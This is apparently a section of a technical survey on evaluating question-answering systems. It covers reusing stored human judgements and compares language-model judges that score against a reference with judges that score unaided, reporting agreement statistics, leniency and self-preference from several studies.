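An evaluator can reuse a stored judgement when a later system gives the same output for the same item and the standard of correctness has not changed. For KBP, the supporting passage must also be the same, unless the evaluator uses the lenient rule. For questions whose answers change over time, the date matters too.

Stored judgements can also help estimate the precision of a system whose output only partly overlaps with earlier output, but the evaluator still has to sample the unjudged part. The estimate also requires a record of how the earlier samples were drawn. Rejected outputs are worth keeping too, because a list of only accepted answers does not distinguish an answer that people rejected from one they never saw.

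An automatic metric's errors may differ between systems, so evaluators cannot safely use human judgements of one system's free text to correct the metric's score for another. Chaganty and colleagues found that the correlation between metric scores and human judgements varied considerably between systems, so each new system needs its own human-judged sample.

An evaluator who cannot pay for new judgements can still report a range. Suppose a new system gives 100 answers, and earlier checkers accepted 60 of them, rejected 15 and never saw the other 25. Its verification rate is between 60% and 85%. Pooled evaluation counts the unseen answers as wrong, so it would give only the lower figure.

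## Language models as the checkers

Language models now do much of the checking that evaluators once paid people to do. These LLM judges work in one of two ways. In matching, the judge sees the question, the system's answer and a reference, and decides whether the answer means the same as the reference. In unaided judging, it sees only the question and the answer, and decides whether the answer is correct.

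In matching, a model compares the output with the reference label from free-form annotation, which allows more flexibility than exact match. In unaided judging, a model replaces the person in posthoc verification. For the question about Beijing's former name, a matching judge with the reference "Peking" should accept "It was called Peking" but reject "Jicheng", which is a different name. An unaided judge could accept "Jicheng" if the model has learned enough of the city's history, but it might also accept an invented name that sounds right.

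A physics question in Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, shows the opposite advantage. The task is to find the total change in entropy when 14 grams of nitrogen double in volume in a reversible expansion at constant temperature. The model Gemma 3 27B answered 2.89 J/K, which is the change in the gas alone. The reference is 0, because the surroundings lose as much entropy as the gas gains. A matching judge only has to compare 2.89 with 0, while a judge without the reference has to work out that "total" includes the surroundings.

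Some evaluations use a judge only as a backup. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) scores answers to search questions by exact match and has GPT-5.6 Luna recheck only the misses. As with human checkers, this method still marks an answer correct when it matches a wrong reference.

### Judging with and without a reference

Chandak and colleagues compared the two methods on three benchmarks. Models answered the questions without seeing multiple-choice options. For the hardest problems in MATH, a set of mathematics questions, a program could determine which answers were right. The table shows how well each way of scoring one model, Qwen 2.5 7B, agreed with the program.

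| Scoring method | Agreement (Scott's π) |
|---|---|
| Matching by DeepSeek V3 | 0.98 |
| Matching by Qwen3 1.7B | 0.97 |
| Unaided judging by DeepSeek V3 | 0.72 |
| Multiple choice, one option at a time | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |

Scott's π resembles kappa but gives a lower score to a judge that accepts too many or too few answers overall. If a system is right 70% of the time, a judge that accepts every answer has a kappa of 0 and a π of about −0.18. A small model with the reference had a much higher π than a model nearly 400 times its size without it.

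No program can grade the other two benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Two of the researchers therefore graded about 800 answers from each benchmark, comparing them with the references and using web search and calculators. Recent models that matched answers to references agreed with a human grader about as well as the two graders agreed with each other. Models that judged answers without references did worse, and more than 80% of the errors that DeepSeek V3 and OpenAI's o4-mini made this way came from accepting answers that the human graders had rejected.

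However, the human graders also compared answers with references, so the result shows that models can do this about as well as people, but not that the references were right. If a reference was wrong and an unaided judge accepted the correct answer, this counted as a false acceptance. The researchers also kept only questions that both graders considered specific enough to answer without options and to have a single right answer. This left 493 questions from MMLU-Pro and 126 of the 198 in GPQA-Diamond. It excluded questions like the one about Beijing, where matching is weakest.

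Scoring written answers by matching also changed the multiple-choice ranking of the models. GPT-4o mini and some other proprietary models rose, while several open-weight models fell. On GPQA-Diamond, scores dropped by more than 20%, and the best model scored 60%. The ranking changed little across the three matching judges.

Evaluating 17 models by matching cost no more than using multiple choice, because models write longer replies when they are given options and the judge adds little to the cost. *BERT-as-a-Judge* proposes a cheaper option, a small model trained to compare answers with references.

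The gain over string matching is also large. *DAFE* (Badshah and Sajjad, 2025) compared several scoring methods with the majority verdict of three human graders. On Natural Questions, a rule that accepts any answer containing a reference had a kappa of 0.37 to 0.48, depending on the model that gave the answers. Language-model judges given the references had kappas of 0.73 to 0.90.

Matching judges can be too strict, though. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal questions, a judge given the official answer rejected 15% of the answers that two of the researchers had accepted, and accepted only 3% of those they had rejected. It therefore scored the system at 62.1%, while the researchers scored it at 72.0%. Some of the rejected answers agreed with the official one but gave less detail.

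### When the judge cannot answer the question

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested how much a model's unaided judging depends on its ability to answer the question itself. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with full worked answers, spending about an hour on each. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an existing benchmark, MT-Bench. Experts then graded 1,200 responses from six models, marking a response wrong if any part of it was wrong. Five of the six models also served as judges, so the researchers knew which questions each judge could answer.

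The table shows each judge's agreement with the experts (kappa) when it graded one response at a time.

| Judge | Could answer: no reference | Could answer: expert reference | Could not answer: no reference | Could not answer: expert reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
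| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.65 |

Without a reference, every judge agreed poorly with the experts on questions it could not answer. Having the judge write its own reference first did not solve the problem. GPT-4o's kappa on these questions was 0.13 with its own reference, slightly lower than with none. An expert reference helped every judge, and the small Qwen model with one did better than GPT-4o without one.

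The reference has to be correct, but a person doesn't have to write it. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the judges' overall kappa was 0.69 with expert references and 0.61 with GPT-4o's answers after people had confirmed they were right. Kappa was 0.46 with no reference and only 0.21 with expert references that the researchers had edited to contain an error. Unchecked references from a model are therefore risky. GPT-4 wrote MT-Bench's references, and Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 they used were wrong or reached the right answer through faulty reasoning.

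Sometimes a judge overruled one of the deliberately wrong references and graded the response correctly. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) treats overruling the reference as a failure. Its experiments swapped the references for other answers, and judges often failed to follow a reference that conflicted with what they had learned. Overruling helps when the reference is wrong but does harm when the judge is wrong, and it makes the score depend on the judge's knowledge again. It would be safer for the judge to score against the reference and flag any reference it disputes for a person to review.

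### Errors that judges and systems share

*Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) offers a simple model of unaided judging, limited to questions that have one answer and come with no other evidence. The judge works out its own answer and compares it with the system's. Suppose its answer is right with probability *c*, independently of the system's, and its mistakes are spread evenly over the *k* − 1 wrong answers. Then

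*s* = *c* and *f* = (1 − *c*)/(*k* − 1)

where *s* and *f* are again the true and false acceptance rates. With four possible answers and a judge that is right 70% of the time, *f* is 0.10. For an open question with countless possible wrong answers, *f* is close to zero, so a weak judge should mostly reject correct answers.

Chandak and colleagues found instead that most of the judges' errors were false acceptances. This may be because the judges made the same mistakes as the systems, or because they accepted plausible answers without working out their own.

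If shared mistakes are part of the cause, judges should be especially lenient towards their own answers. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 3,800 questions from medical students' flashcards. Five models answered the questions, and nine models, including the same five, graded the answers. Four of the five accepted their own answers 7.9 to 16.3 percentage points more often than judges from other model families accepted those answers. The exception, Qwen3-4B, accepted its own answers 4.4 points less often. Five of six comparisons between models of the same family also showed a preference of 4.0 to 11.5 points.

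These biases are large enough to matter, since the two best models were 9.4 points apart when physicians graded the same answers. But the comparison doesn't separate self-preference from general leniency, because a judge that accepts more of every model's answers would also accept more of its own. Subtracting each judge's excess acceptance of unrelated models' answers would give a better estimate of self-preference.

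Krumdick and colleagues found that, on average, judges accepted their own incorrect responses more often than those of other models. The gap was especially large when the judges had no reference or had written the reference themselves. Part of the gap probably comes from competence, since a model's own incorrect responses are all to questions it failed.

Judges from different developers can share errors too. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares three language models with Jev, a cheaper model specialised for decisions. On 92 items from the medical benchmark HealthBench that Jev had judged wrongly, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, compared with 27.5% expected if their errors were independent. The median verdict of the three language models matched Jev's on 82 of 84 errors that Jev made with high confidence. Some of these apparent errors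 may be mistakes in the human labels, and agreement among the four models could help to find them.

A panel of judges gives less protection against errors than its size suggests. In the German clinical study, the best vote among five models had a kappa only 0.001 higher than the best single judge's. Voting worked better for Badshah and Sajjad, whose judges all had references. For Llama's answers to HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, three judges had kappas of 0.83 to 0.90 individually and 0.95 when their votes were combined. Voting probably removes slips in comparing two answers more easily than errors that several models learned from similar data.

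*GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German law exams, uses three language models from different developers as judges. Each is given the reference solution, and the final score is the median of their scores. As a check on their grading, the judges also score three planted answers for each case: the reference solution itself, the solution to another case, and a repetition of the facts. The last two should score badly, though their errors are cruder than those a capable model would make.

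### Whether agreement with people is a fair test

Researchers usually validate a judge by measuring its agreement with people, and the result depends on which people they compare it with. In the German study, ten physicians graded the same 200 questions, with the flashcard's answer in view as guidance. Pairs of physicians had an average kappa of 0.61. A single physician compared with the majority of the other nine had a kappa of 0.71, because a majority vote reduces the effect of individual errors. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, had a kappa of 0.69 with the majority of all ten. Philipp and colleagues compared this with 0.71, a fairer baseline than 0.61, which would have made the model look better than a physician.

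*Auto-Features*, the collection of car adverts, compares a model with individual annotators. Students and Gemini 3.6 Flash each chose which of about 16 catalogue features a phrase referred to. Kappa was 0.68 between the model and the students, and 0.64 between students. However, the first figure comes from 1,301 records and the second from only 108 tasks that more than one student had done. The confidence intervals overlap, and the paper claims only that the model was as reliable as another human annotator.

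The students and the model may have agreed partly because they chose from the same lists of suggestions, which earlier Gemini models had helped to rank. The team also used Gemini 3.6 Flash to screen the students and replaced 30 records from two annotator accounts with the model's own choices. Manual review confirmed that both annotators had misread the task, but the replacement was bound to raise the model's agreement with the human labels. It rose from 0.687 to 0.693.

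A more basic problem is that people may accept wrong answers. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are right, and people accept all 80 and also 8 of the 20 wrong ones. A perfect judge then disagrees with them on 8 answers and has a kappa of 0.71, while a judge that repeats their mistakes has a kappa of 1. A kappa of about 0.7, like those in the two studies above, could therefore come from a good judge and lenient people, or from a flawed judge and careful people.

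A difference in strictness also doesn't show which grader is wrong. In *Advanced Financial Reasoning at Scale* (2025), people scored models' essays on a professional finance exam 5.6 points higher on average than an LLM grader did. The LLM grader may have been too harsh, since its instructions were to be strict and follow the marking details exactly, or the people may have been generous.

Agreement is also a poor measure of whether a judge can recognise the limits of its knowledge. The German physicians could decline to grade an answer outside their expertise, and the median rate at which they declined rose from 2.7% on the easiest questions to 13.7% on the hardest. Seven of the nine models declined at most 0.51% of the time overall, and two of the best, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, never declined, so their output doesn't show which verdicts a physician should review.

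### What stronger models change

Han, Zhou and Yuan (November 2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, avoided the problem of lenient people by using a program to calculate the answers to 755 questions about perovskite solar cells from 45,441 device records. A typical question asks for a median or a count across many published papers. Qwen3-14B answered each question in six set-ups, which ranged from using no sources to querying the database. Only 20.4% of its 4,530 answers were right.

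| Judge | What it saw besides the question and answer | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Reference | 0.1% | 2.3% | 0.98 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Retrieved passages and query results | 8.9% | 33.2% | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Nothing | 11.1% | 30.7% | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-14B | Reference | 10.3% | 16.6% | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-14B | Nothing | 45.7% | 41.1% | 0.09 |
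| Qwen3-8B | Reference | 17.0% | 7.3% | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-8B | Nothing | 58.0% | 22.4% | 0.11 |

Opus checked answers almost perfectly when it had a reference and a rule for how closely an answer had to match it. Without them, it was much better than the small models but still rejected nearly a third of the correct answers. Retrieving passages barely helped, because eight aren't enough to confirm a statistic drawn from hundreds of papers.

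Judging unaided, Opus put overall accuracy at 23.0%, which was close to the true figure only because it wrongly accepted about as many answers as it wrongly rejected. These errors did not balance for the system that queried the database. Opus accepted 46.6% of that system's wrong answers, compared with 6% to 11% for the systems that searched text, and scored it at 66.4% when its true accuracy was 52.6%. Correcting that score with Opus's average error rates across all six systems would raise it to about 95%. Each system therefore needs its own error rates, as in Fiedler's comparison of Gemma and Qwen.

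When unaided, both small judges gave first place to the system that had no sources, although only 4.2% of its answers were right. Qwen3-14B was judging its own answers, and Qwen3-8B belongs to the same family, so shared errors may have added to the effect of the judges' lower ability.

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, also found that the information a judge is given matters more than which model it is. They tested how well three judges could tell whether text was faithful to its source. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. Balanced accuracy, where 50% is chance, was 57% to 59% without the source and 78% to 80% with it. In one case, a system replied that its documents did not give the cost of adding a second floor to a house. A judge found no error in three attempts without the documents, but identified the passage that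 gave the cost when it had them.

A reference is a poor substitute for the source when many outputs are acceptable. For news summaries, a correct reference summary on its own did not help the judge. Giving the judge both the article and the reference removed 82% of the precision gained from the article alone, probably because a good summary can include different details from the reference. A reference did help on questions with a single answer.

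Other 2026 results suggest that newer models still need something to check against. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), GPT-5.4 agreed with human labels on 56% of 200 free-text responses when it saw only the request and the response. The much older GPT-4.1 mini agreed on 54%, and chance was 50%. In *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Kranti and Vajjala, 2026), adding a reference reversed up to 85% of a judge's verdicts in some settings, and the changes generally agreed with human judgements.

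Stronger models are thus very good at comparing a short answer with a reference, but a judge without tools still lacks any fact that is in neither its training nor its prompt. Giving judges tools could change this. A judge that could query the database might have calculated the missing reference and matched the answer against it, but Han and colleagues did not test one.
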